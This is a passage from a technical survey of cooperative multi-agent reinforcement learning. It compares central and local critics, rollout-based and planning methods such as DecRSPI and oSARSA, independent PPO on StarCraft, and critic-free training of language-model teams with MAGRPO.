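and the learner picks the weights $w_i$ that minimise the average squared error. At the best fit, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every agent's score. The error then adds nothing to the average of critic times score, so the gradient is exact. In the climbing game, a critic of this form cannot represent the fact that A earns 11 alongside A and −30 alongside B. It still produces the correct gradient, which means that the gradient never used that fact.

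In 2018, researchers compared separate controllers with a central critic against distributed REINFORCE and a single central controller that saw both agents' observations. They used six standard two-agent benchmarks, including Dec-Tiger and Box Pushing. Separate controllers with a central critic did best on almost all the tasks, both at horizon 10 and with an infinite horizon, but stayed below the best known values.

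The central controller performed poorly even though it can represent every policy that the separate controllers can. The researchers suggest that it had too many joint histories to explore before training ended. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 10, each agent may have heard any of 512 sequences of sounds, so a central controller has 262,144 pairs of sequences to explore.

The advantage over distributed REINFORCE is harder to interpret. The REINFORCE learners used sampled rewards and had no critic, so the experiment changed both whether the agents had a critic and what the critic could see. A fair test of central information would have given each independent learner its own critic.

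### What a central critic leaves unchanged

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make that comparison in theory. If both critics are exact, an agent's own critic is the average of the central one over everything the agent cannot see:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

An agent with a local critic uses this average directly. An agent with a central critic uses values that differ from run to run, and averages them over many updates. The expected gradient is the same either way, so a central critic cannot help the agents escape a poor policy that attracts independent learners.

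In the climbing game, a central critic can store all nine payoffs, including the 11 for choosing A together. But agent 1's update still averages over agent 2's current choices, and when agent 2 chooses at random, that average favours C. In Lyu and colleagues' 50 runs with each kind of critic, both types of team settled on C, for a reward of 5, while a central controller always learned to get the 11.

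That result also casts doubt on Lyu and colleagues' claim, in the same paper, that learning with history-based critics converges to a local optimum that is guaranteed to be a Nash equilibrium. A similar claim appears in the 2018 comparison. Both agents choosing C is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 could raise the reward to 6 by switching to B. The runs probably stalled because B had become too rare.

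The claim is also false in general. Lyu and colleagues cite Peshkin and colleagues for it, but Theorem 3 in the cited paper proves that some local optima are not equilibria. Always taking the safe branch in the coordination game can be such an optimum. A central critic does not remove it, because even an exact critic, which values a match on the risky branch at 10, leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

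Central and local critics do differ in the noise of their updates. For a single step, the central critic adds

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \big\|\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big\|^2\Big]$$

to the total variance of the gradient estimate, and this can never be negative. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an earlier version of the result, which assumed that all agents' controllers have the same form.

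Part of the extra noise comes from the teammates' actions, as Kuba and colleagues also showed, and part comes from their observations. For example, suppose two agents each see a random bit and try to guess the other's. The team earns 10 if both guesses are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Nothing an agent sees helps it guess, so an exact local critic always gives 0 and the agent's policy does not change. A central critic receives both bits and gives accurate values of 10, −10 or 0, but their variance of 50 is noise to an agent that cannot see its teammate's bit.

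These results assume exact critics, but central information helps when the critic has to be learned. In a one-step game, agent 1's own critic estimates rewards averaged over agent 2's actions, so these estimates have to be relearned when agent 2 changes its policy. A central critic estimates the reward for each joint action, which stays the same. In longer tasks, the central critic's estimates also depend on what the teammates will do later, so they can still go out of date, but less has to be relearned.

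In practice the two effects often roughly cancel. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference between central and local critics on most of the common benchmarks they tried, though local critics did better in tasks that reward stable policies. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes a trade-off in which central critics tend to have less bias while they are still learning, but local critics give steadier updates and scale better to large teams.

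### Critics that see only the state

Many well-known methods, including COMA, give the critic the true state but not the agents' histories. The state is compact and easy to learn from, but it omits the information the agents base their decisions on.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can bias the gradient and give Dec-Tiger as an example. The values they print (13.89 for one joint history and −16.175 for either state) match agents that each act on a single sound, not the policy the paper describes. The effect still occurs under the best four-step policy, in which both agents listen three times and each opens a door only if all three of its sounds agree.

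At the third step, listening again is worth about 11.0 to the team on average if an agent's first two sounds agree, but only about 2.4 if they differ, because that agent will not open a door. A critic that sees only the tiger's position and the time step gives 8.8 in both cases, and collecting more runs does not correct this.

Amato expects agents with such a critic to stop listening and open a door on the chance of a good outcome. This may not happen with Dec-Tiger's usual rewards, because two agents without information lose 2 points by listening and 15 on average by opening the same door. The bias would do more harm in a task where agents lose more points by gathering information than by guessing.

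Critics that see only the state can work well when the agents' observations reveal nearly everything, as Amato says they do in the StarCraft battles. They can also work when memory does not help. In the grid-meeting tasks, for example, an agent that knows its own position can go to an agreed cell and wait. In other tasks, the safe choice is a critic that sees both the state and the histories, as in the policy gradient theorem. This critic is unbiased but in theory adds still more variance. Amato reports that it nevertheless often performs best, and that nobody knows exactly why.

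### Improving one agent at a time with simulated rollouts

A rollout is a simulated run from a chosen situation to the end of the task. DecRSPI, which Wu and colleagues compared with DGD, uses rollouts to try every action an agent could take, even if the agent is currently unlikely to take it.

Each agent has a controller with one layer of $N$ nodes per time step. Each node specifies one action and, for each possible next observation, the probability of moving to each node in the next layer. The controllers start out random, and training proceeds as follows.

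1. The algorithm runs the simulator many times with simple heuristic policies and records the states at every step. The share of runs in each state at step $t$ gives an estimated distribution $b$, called a belief. The algorithm produces $N$ beliefs for each step.
2. It starts at the last step and works backwards. For each belief, it takes one node from each agent's controller and improves these nodes in turn.
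3. To improve agent $i$'s node, it holds the other agents fixed and considers each action $a_i$. Rollouts estimate a table $\Phi(o_i, q')$, the future reward if the agent then observes $o_i$ and moves to node $q'$.
4. A linear program uses the table to choose the transition probabilities $x(o_i, q')$.
5. Further rollouts from $b$ compare the resulting options, and the agent keeps the best action with its transitions.
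6. The agents continue taking turns until none can improve. The algorithm then moves to the next belief, and after the last one to the previous time step.

The linear program is

$$\max_x \sum_{o_i} \sum_{q'} \Phi(o_i, q')\, x(o_i, q') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 0, \quad \sum_{q'} x(o_i, q') = 1 \ \text{for each } o_i.$$

Each observation has its own constraint, so the solution puts all the probability on the best next node for that observation. The trained controllers are therefore deterministic except where nodes tie.

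Working backwards removes the trap in the coordination game, even with one node per step. DGD has to learn both steps together, whereas this approach learns the second step first. Random heuristics visit the risky branch about half the time, so the belief for the second step includes it. The agents take turns learning at that step and learn to match their actions. When the algorithm reaches the first step, the risky branch is already worth 10, so agent 1 chooses it over the safe 5.

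Taking turns also prevents two good changes from combining into a bad one. But agents that take turns cannot find an improvement that requires two of them to change together. In the climbing game, if agent 2 starts at C, both agents move to B by the same path as in Q-learning, and the search stops at a payoff of 7. If agent 1 moves first, the team reaches 11 only if agent 2's random starting action is A, which has a one in three chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their search can get stuck at such a poor equilibrium.

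Another weakness is that the beliefs average over all the simulated runs and ignore what the agents observed in them. In Dec-Tiger, which Wu and colleagues did not test, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side at every step, whatever the heuristic policies do. Every belief is then close to 50–50, so listening looks better than opening a door. Even a node meant for agents that have already heard two matching sounds would be evaluated as if they had heard nothing, so the resulting policy would probably keep listening.

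Wu and colleagues give no error bound for the whole algorithm, because the heuristics may miss important situations and errors can accumulate from the last step to the first. They do bound the error of each rollout estimate. With the 20 rollouts used in most experiments, the 95% confidence bound allows an estimate to exceed the true value by more than a quarter of the range of possible totals. Results still stopped improving after about 10 samples in two of the three benchmarks, though Box Pushing needed about 40.

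DecRSPI's main advantage is that it needs relatively little memory and computing time. Memory grows in proportion to the number of agents and the horizon, and computing time grows with the square of the horizon. On the Mars rover task with 20 steps, DecRSPI took 49.8 seconds and found policies nearly as good as those of a leading planner with a full model, which could take more than four hours. It also beat DGD in a sensor network with up to 20 agents and about 3.5 billion joint actions. However, it requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state and reveal every agent's observations, and someone has to supply useful heuristics.

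### Reweighting whole runs

*Monte-Carlo Expectation Maximization for Decentralized POMDPs*, by Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings, presents a method that also learns from simulated runs but uses no gradient step or learning rate. The method is for endless tasks and finite-state controllers. It first rescales every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so that it can treat the reward as the probability of success. Maximising the discounted reward is then the same as maximising the probability of success.

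Each iteration begins with a batch of runs under the current controllers. Every opening stretch of a run, from the start to some step $\tau$, receives the weight

$$w_\tau = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{\tau}\, \hat r_\tau,$$

where $\hat r_\tau$ is the rescaled reward at its last step. The new probability of an action in a controller node is the weighted number of times the agent took that action there, divided by the weighted number of times it was in that node. If the node has a total weight of 10 and the action accounts for 7 of it, the new probability is 0.7. The same counting updates the moves between nodes.

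In this plain form, an agent could do the counting by itself, because the weights depend only on time and the shared reward. The method shares DGD's main weakness of converging only to a local optimum. An action with probability zero never appears in the runs, so its probability stays at zero.

To improve exploration, the simulator sometimes chooses actions using a policy based on the full state, and the learner corrects the weights for this. This step needs central information. In Dec-Tiger, the method reached −10.86, compared with −20 for always listening and a best known value of 13.44. In Box Pushing, it scored 59.76 after 32 seconds, while a version of the algorithm that used the full model scored 39.83 after 22 minutes. These were the best of 10 random starts.

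The largest test was a 50 by 50 grid of traffic lights, with one agent for each of the 2,500 crossings. In fewer than 20 iterations, the agents matched a hand-written policy that observes all the queues, the same kind of policy that had guided their exploration. A version with neither guided exploration nor weighted runs stayed at 0 throughout, so the experiment mainly shows that separate agents can learn to reproduce good central behaviour on a very large scale.

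### Choosing all the decision rules together

The climbing game is easy for a planner that chooses both actions at once. When there are several steps and private observations, at each step the planner must choose a joint decision rule, which specifies every agent's action for each history that agent might have. An occupancy state describes the situations the team could be in, which the planner needs to know.

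An occupancy state $\mu_t(s, \mathbf{h})$ gives the probability that the world is in state $s$ and the agents have the joint history $\mathbf{h}$, given the decision rules so far. In Dec-Tiger, the occupancy state has eight entries after both agents listen once. The probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents have heard it there is 0.361. The probability that it is on the left and both have heard it on the right is 0.011. The two cases where it is on the left and the agents have heard different sides have probability 0.064 each. The other four entries, for a tiger on the right, mirror these.

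If the planner picks the joint decision rule $\mathbf{d}$, the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{d}(\mathbf{h})$, and the next occupancy state is

$$\mu_{t+1}\big(s', (\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o})\big) = \sum_s \mu_t(s, \mathbf{h})\, \Pr(s', \mathbf{o} \mid s, \mathbf{a}).$$

The planner sees no observations while it plans, so nothing about this update is random. The team problem has become a single-agent problem with known transitions, in which the states are occupancy states and the actions are joint decision rules. The usual equation for optimal values applies:

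$$V_t(\mu) = \max_{\mathbf{d}} \Big[\sum_{s, \mathbf{h}} \mu(s, \mathbf{h})\, R(s, \mathbf{d}(\mathbf{h})) + \gamma V_{t+1}(\mu')\Big],$$

where $\mu'$ is the next occupancy state. No agent has to guess how its teammates will change, because the planner sets all their rules. There is no credit to divide either, because the planner judges the rules as a set.

Occupancy states are continuous, so a table cannot list their values. But if the rest of the plan is fixed, each pair of state and joint history has an expected future reward $\alpha(s, \mathbf{h})$. The plan's value is the sum of these rewards weighted by each pair's probability under $\mu$, so it is linear in $\mu$. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions over all plans.

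The method of Dibangoye and Buffet, oSARSA, stores only the linear functions for its current plan, one per step. It repeats the following cycle.

1. Starting from the first step, it usually picks the joint decision rule that looks best under the stored functions, and occasionally picks one at random.
2. It estimates the occupancy states that the new plan produces from a batch of sampled runs, or computes them from a model.
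3. If the new plan is better than the current one, it keeps it.
4. It updates the linear functions from the rewards and the values at the next step.

Finding the best rule in the first step is hard. Before the last step of Dec-Tiger at horizon 4, an agent may have heard any of eight sequences of sounds, so it has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible rules, and the two agents have about 43 million possible pairs of rules. oSARSA avoids checking every pair by solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Such programs can take exponential time to solve, but Dibangoye and Buffet found that an easier version without the 0–1 restriction often gave the right answer.

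oSARSA provably converges to an optimal plan under demanding conditions, whereas DGD has no such guarantee. The estimates of the occupancy states must be accurate, and the method must try every joint decision rule in every reachable occupancy state infinitely often. The proof relies on such a search eventually trying every deterministic plan. Dec-Tiger already has more than 200 trillion of these plans at horizon 4, so the guarantee gives little indication of how soon a good plan will appear.

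Dibangoye and Buffet note that they meet the accuracy condition only when they have a model of the task. This explains an apparent disagreement with Amato, who knows of no model-free method that is guaranteed to find the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP.

The wider search still helped a great deal in practice. In the infinite-horizon version of Box Pushing, with a discount factor of 0.9, oSARSA scored 144.57, against about 59 for both distributed REINFORCE and the reweighting method. The best known value is 224.43. Histories also have to be shortened to keep the problem manageable, so oSARSA's learned functions used only the last three joint observations in Dec-Tiger and only the last one in the other tasks.

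### Choosing the rules one agent at a time

Peralez and colleagues reduce the computation each update needs by having the planner choose the agents' rules in sequence. It picks agent 1's rule, records the effect in the occupancy state, then picks agent 2's. The agents still act simultaneously when they carry out the plan. In principle, choosing in sequence gives as good a result as choosing both rules together, because the maximum over pairs of rules equals the maximum over agent 1's rule of the maximum over agent 2's.

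With one linear function for the future and only one agent's rule to choose, the planner can treat each of that agent's histories separately. For each history, it calculates the expected reward of every action and picks the action with the highest. In the Dec-Tiger example, this takes 24 sums per agent (3 actions for each of 8 histories), whereas choosing both agents' rules simultaneously would mean comparing 43 million pairs of rules. The worst-case complexity of an update falls from doubly exponential to polynomial, but the plan has $n$ times as many steps for $n$ agents.

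The whole problem is still hard despite this saving in computation, because the computation needed is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions, and both can grow exponentially. A single stored function also assumes that the later agents keep their current rules. In the climbing game, agent 1 would then choose its best response to agent 2's current action, and the search could get stuck again at the poor equilibrium at B. Storing one function for every possible response would avoid this but undo the saving. Peralez and colleagues instead use random exploration, a set of heuristic policies and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse plan to escape a local optimum.

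In tests with a full model and two agents, the sequential version matched or beat the simultaneous one at every horizon from 10 to 100. In Dec-Tiger with three agents and 10 steps, the simultaneous version ran out of time and the sequential one scored 11.29. The largest team, seven recycling robots, earned 185.50 over 10 steps, about twice as much as either kind of independent learner.

Some of these plans are still far from optimal. In the five-agent version of Dec-Tiger, the sequential method scored 3.84 at horizon 4 but −5.43 at horizon 8. Using the four-step plan twice would have scored 7.68, because agents can ignore the sounds from the first round and start again. At horizon 6 the method scored −0.16, the same as following the four-step plan with two steps of listening. So even a search over the whole team's rules can miss a simple improvement on a task with two states and three actions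 per agent.

### How the methods compare

The table sets each method against three of DGD's faults and lists what it requires beyond DGD's shared reward and local records.

| Method | Changing teammates | Noisy credit | Poor stopping points | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic with all histories | The critic goes out of date less, but simultaneous updates can still clash | Less noise from later rewards, but more from teammates than an exact local critic | Same expected gradient as DGD, so the same traps | All agents' histories and actions during training |
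| Central critic with the state only | As above | Often easier to learn, but can be biased | The bias can shift where learning stops | The true state and all actions during training |
| Reweighted runs | Agents still update together | Large batches of runs | Local optima, with some help from guided exploration | A simulator, the range of rewards and a policy to guide exploration |
| DecRSPI | Agents improve in turn | Repeated rollouts with teammates fixed | Avoids some traps, but not those that need a joint change | A simulator that can start from chosen states, and heuristics |
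| oSARSA, all agents at once | The planner sets all the rules | No need to divide credit | None in the limit, under demanding conditions | A model or very accurate estimates, and a hard optimisation at each step |
| oSARSA, one agent at a time | The planner sets all the rules | No need to divide credit | Can still stop at poor plans in practice | A full model in the tests, which covered up to seven agents |

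## How do independent learners perform when their policies are large neural networks?

In Dec-Tiger and Box Pushing, independent learners fell far short of the best known policies. On some much larger problems, where every policy is a neural network and training lasts tens of millions of steps, they have matched or beaten methods that train centrally. Most of those problems are weakly coupled, though. The agents also often shared network weights, which made them less independent than the agents in distributed gradient descent (DGD).

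### Independent PPO on StarCraft

By 2020, research on cooperative teams had largely moved to central critics and other estimates of the whole team's value. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these methods were necessary in StarCraft battles. The team ran independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent's critic uses only local observations, on 16 maps at the game's hardest difficulty setting.

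On three hard maps, IPPO's median win rates after 10 million steps were 80% on corridor, 60% with six units against eight, and 90% with eight against nine. The published figures for MAPPO, whose critic sees the full state, were 0%, 9% and 80%. IPPO also beat QMIX on these maps. QMIX is a central method that learns action values for each agent and combines them into a value for the team. On two easy maps, both IPPO and MAPPO won almost every battle.

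The MAPPO figures came from a separate paper, so the two methods may have differed in other ways besides their critics. But when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own IPPO a critic that saw the full state, it did substantially worse on several hard maps. They suggest that the full state can make a critic harder to train because it is larger and contains irrelevant details.

### A broader comparison

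*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods on 25 tasks, with each method tuned separately for each type of task. Besides StarCraft, the tasks included a foraging game, where some food items need several agents to lift them, and a warehouse, where robots earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf.

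Four of the methods form two matched pairs, with advantage actor–critic (A2C) and PPO each trained using either local critics or a central one. The table gives their average returns over five runs on some of the tasks.

| Task | A2C, local critics | A2C, central critic | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game, 25 rounds | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.6 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.1 |
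| StarCraft, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 18.6 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| StarCraft, 10 mixed units | 10.7 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 3 items | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 8.2 | 8.4 | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 26.3 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 6.5 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 27.0 |

IPPO's large lead over MAPPO on the corridor map disappeared in the benchmark, which measured returns instead of win rates and trained the agents for four times as long. Because of these differences, the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But MAPPO's earlier win rate of 0% probably had more to do with its tuning or training time than with central critics in general. MAPPO clearly beat IPPO on two of the benchmark's five StarCraft maps and did about equally well on the other three.

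### Which explanations for the good results hold up?

Weak coupling has the best support. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a team in a StarCraft battle can turn one difficult act of coordination into a sequence of easier ones. For example, if two units aim at different enemies, one of them can switch a moment later with little harm done. In the climbing game, a mismatch can immediately lose the team 30 points. IPPO also failed in a version of Stag Hunt, a game that penalises agents for trying to catch prey without enough help.

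The benchmark's matrix games also support this explanation. In the climbing game, all four methods in the table earned 7 points per round, which is the payoff of the poor equilibrium where both agents choose B. They would have earned 11 per round if both agents had always chosen A. In a related game, a team can earn 10 points in two ways, but it is penalised if its agents mix the two, and a safe option earns 2. All nine methods learned to earn 10 per round when there was no penalty, but they learned the safe option when the penalty was 25 or more, so central training did not protect against this kind of coupling.

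In the warehouse tasks, coupling between robots explains the gap between IPPO and MAPPO better than sparse rewards do. IPPO earned 96% of MAPPO's return with two robots, but only 64% with four in the same warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots can block one another in the narrow passages, while two rarely do. If sparse rewards were the main cause, the gap would be wider with two robots, because rewards are sparser there.

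Independent learning doesn't require frequent rewards, since IPPO learned in all three warehouse tasks, where rewards are infrequent. COMA, which has a central critic, trained for just as long, but its return never exceeded 1.2 in these tasks. QMIX's returns were even lower, but it was given only a tenth as many training steps because it can reuse old data.

The evidence on clipped updates is mixed. When Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed all clipping from IPPO, it did poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not match the gains from clipping, so clipping does more than slow learning. The researchers think clipping may block updates that would be disastrous while teammates are changing.

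A2C with local critics has no clipping, yet in the benchmark it did at least as well as IPPO on the StarCraft map corridor and on all seven foraging tasks. It did much worse than IPPO on another StarCraft map, scoring 4.4 against 19.4, and in the two-robot warehouse. A2C can often do without clipping, possibly because it uses each batch of data only once, whereas PPO reuses it.

IPPO's networks had no recurrent memory, so recurrence can't explain its success in 2020. They received at most the last four observations, and only the latest one on three easier maps. This doesn't show that memory is unimportant in general, because the StarCraft challenge is a weak test of it. SMACv2, a 2022 revision of the challenge, randomises unit types and starting positions. The paper introducing it reports that a policy responding only to the time step could win a fair share of battles on many of the original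 maps.

Yang and Liu's more recent cloud-scheduling tests showed no clear winner between IPPO and MAPPO either.

### What shared parameters change

In Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' experiments, all agents shared the same network weights, as did the agents that produced the benchmark figures above. Papoudakis and colleagues also gave the network each agent's identity as an extra input, so that agents with the same weights could still behave differently.

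A simple controller shows what this does to learning. Suppose agent $i$ chooses between two actions, and the log-odds of the first are

$$w \cdot o_i + u_i,$$

where $o_i$ is its observation, $w$ is a set of weights common to all agents, and $u_i$ is a number that belongs to agent $i$ alone. Only agent $i$'s own experience changes $u_i$. But the gradient for $w$ adds up the scores of every agent, so one agent's experience changes how all of them respond to what they see. The agents can play different roles, but they can't learn separately.

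Sharing weights pools the agents' data, which was a large advantage in the adding game and the modular robot. Papoudakis and colleagues also ran every method with separate weights for each agent. The average return of the nine methods was higher with shared weights in every group of tasks except the matrix games, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For individual methods and tasks, the gains were sometimes large, especially where rewards were sparse.

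IPPO's results are good evidence that a team can learn without a central critic. They are weaker evidence that it can learn without central training, because this kind of training pools data or gradients at every update.

### A return to critic-free gradients

Researchers working with language models have returned to a method much closer to DGD. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-agent group relative policy optimisation (MAGRPO). It extends GRPO, which trains a single language model without a critic by comparing several answers to the same question.

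In MAGRPO, each agent is a pretrained language model that has its own parameters and receives its own prompt. Its action is a complete response, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

The team tries the same task $G$ times, and each attempt produces one joint response and one shared reward. For tasks with several turns, $R^{(g)}$ is the total reward of attempt $g$ from the current turn onwards. Agent $i$ then follows

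$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \left(R^{(g)} - \bar R\right) \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i\big(a_i^{(g)} \mid h_i^{(g)}\big), \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} R^{(g)}.$$

This is the DGD estimate with the group's average reward as a baseline. Every agent multiplies the score of its own response by the same number as its teammates.

MAGRPO's average comes from the team's joint returns, which is why Liu and colleagues describe the method as central training. But the average uses only rewards that every agent receives, so separate agents could compute it themselves if they all restarted the same task together and agreed on which attempts belong to a group. In this respect MAGRPO is more independent than IPPO with shared weights.

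Many other teams of language models are less independent. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes two systems that answer questions by searching for documents. Each has three trainable agents, for jobs such as rewriting the query and writing the answer, but all three update one shared model.

The group average is not quite the kind of baseline that leaves the gradient alone, because it includes the attempt it is compared with. That attempt contributes $1/G$ of the average, so the expected update is

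$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_i] = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\nabla_{\theta_i} V$$

in a one-turn task. With four attempts, the update is a quarter too short on average, but it points in the right direction. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) corrects this by multiplying by $G/(G-1)$. A higher learning rate would have the same effect.

*MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that in tasks with several turns, different attempts lead to different prompts at later turns, yet the usual group method still compares the attempts with one another. An attempt may look good only because its second prompt was easy. This adds noise, just as a poor baseline does.

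MAGRPO also shares DGD's difficulty in assigning credit to individual agents. If an attempt earns more than average, both agents raise the probability of what they wrote, even if one of them contributed nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that MAGRPO doesn't directly address such free-riding. Other methods, including the one in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), are designed to turn the shared reward into a separate signal for each agent.

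### What MAGRPO's agents learned

Liu and colleagues first trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write together in a single turn. In one task, one agent wrote a short summary of a Reddit post while the other wrote a detailed one. Training raised the team's score from 23.2% to 94.5%. A single untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 36.7% and took about three times as long.

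The score measures the relative length of the two texts, their shared vocabulary and how many kinds of transition word they contain. It doesn't measure whether the summaries are accurate. The result therefore shows that two separate learners can jointly optimise a shared reward, but it is only weak evidence of how well they write.

The coding experiments used a better measure, the percentage of tests passed. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function, and another wrote the main function without seeing the helper. The table gives results on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set that Liu and colleagues built from problems two agents can usefully divide.

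| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two 3-billion-parameter models, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| The same two models with MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| The same two models with MAGRPO and error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

The pair trained with MAGRPO did much better than the untrained pair. The fairest comparison with the larger single model uses the one-turn version, because error reports give a team information that the single model did not have. In that comparison, the team scored 4 points lower on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on the problems chosen for cooperation.

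The agents found several ways to divide the work. Often, the main agent called the helper function but also wrote its own solution in case the helper failed. Sometimes it instead had the helper solve one part of the problem repeatedly, which was more efficient but failed if the helper made a mistake. Liu and colleagues report that the main agent typically chose the more conservative roles. Like listening in Dec-Tiger, writing a backup solution is a safe choice when an agent can't be sure what its teammate will do.

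### Central critics, local critics or none

In a later paper, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether language-model teams would do better with critics by comparing MAGRPO with two actor–critic methods. CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that reads only that agent's history, while CoLLM-CC uses a single critic that reads the histories of all agents. The critics are language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

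They treat MAGRPO as a version of REINFORCE for teams, and their proof that its gradient is unbiased, which leaves out the baseline, rests on Peshkin and colleagues' theorem about DGD. In this version of MAGRPO, the agents sample $K$ joint responses at every point in the conversation. The attempts at each turn therefore start from the same history, which fixes the problem of comparing different prompts. But the conversation branches at every turn, so with $n$ agents and $H$ turns one episode needs

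$$nK\,\frac{K^H - 1}{K - 1}$$

responses. For two agents and $K = 4$, that is 40 responses over two turns and 680 over four. Liu and colleagues therefore reduced $K$ to 2 for their four-turn tasks, which brings the number down to 60. The methods with critics need only 8, because they follow a single conversation.

The experiments covered five tasks with two agents each. The writing tasks again used two 1.7-billion-parameter models, and the others paired a 3-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter model. In one Minecraft task the agents built a word out of blocks, and in the other they built a house while spiders attacked. The score for both measures how closely the result overlaps with the target. The last column gives the score of the better of two fine-tuned single models, which had 4 billion parameters for writing and 7 billion for the other tasks. All scores are percentages,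 averaged over five runs.

| Task | Turns | MAGRPO, no critic | CoLLM-DC, local critics | CoLLM-CC, central critic | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Expanding abstracts | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Coding | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 62.5 |
| Building a word | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 | 49.8 |
| Building a house | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

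Liu and colleagues conclude that all three methods do about equally well on short tasks with frequent rewards, while the central critic does best on tasks that are long or have sparse rewards. The writing scores differ by no more than 2 points, which fits the first conclusion.

In coding, where one wrong token can make a program fail, MAGRPO ended less than a point behind the central critic. It needed about 5,000 steps to level off, compared with 2,000 with the central critic, but each step with the critic took longer. The complete training run on one H200 processor took 11.1 hours with a central critic and 4.5 hours with MAGRPO. If each step is one sample and training ran at a constant speed, both methods levelled off after roughly two and a half hours.

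The central critic had a large lead in final score only in building words. It also led by 1.8 points in building houses, and its agents kept more of their health. Liu and colleagues tested on only two structures for each Minecraft task and 16 coding problems, so these averages depend heavily on a few cases. The longer tasks also gave MAGRPO fewer responses to compare at each point, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the longer horizon from the effect of having fewer responses.

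CoLLM-DC, which uses local critics, did worse than MAGRPO, which has no critic, in coding and in both Minecraft tasks. Outdated critics would be expected to cause this, and MAGRPO avoids that problem. Exact local and central critics would give the same expected gradient, so the difficulty here is in learning the critic. CoLLM-DC failed even though its critics received a measure of the team's progress, which local critics would often lack.

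Four turns is still a short horizon compared with the 10 to 100 steps of the Dec-POMDP tests. These methods treat each response as one action, even though it can contain hundreds of tokens.

### Normalising each agent separately

Standard GRPO also divides the difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, a step that MAGRPO omits. *Dr. MAS* (2026) shows that using the same average and standard deviation for every agent in a team can make training unstable, and computes them separately for each agent instead.

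If every agent acts once in every attempt, the agents all record the same rewards, and separate normalisation changes nothing. It matters when some agents act more often than others. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the recorded rewards, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ those of agent $k$'s. With common normalisation, the average square of the number that multiplies agent $k$'s scores is

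$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

With separate normalisation, the expression is always 1. Suppose nearly all the records come from an agent whose attempts succeed 95% of the time, while a search agent acts only in attempts that are going badly, of which 20% succeed. The expression is then about 15 for the search agent. Its updates are very noisy, mostly because it works on hard cases.

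In the experiments, common normalisation led to unstable training and slow improvement. Giving each agent its own mean or its own standard deviation helped, and using both gave the most stable training and the highest final performance.

A second test, on competition mathematics, used one Qwen3-8B model for every role. Dr. MAS scored 54.8 on the 2024 AIME, 39.4 on the 2025 AIME and 59.3 on OlympiadBench. The method in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) scored 50.0, 35.2 and 56.8 on the same benchmarks. This test compared two complete training methods, so the normalisation may not account for the whole difference.

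### Modelling what the partner knows

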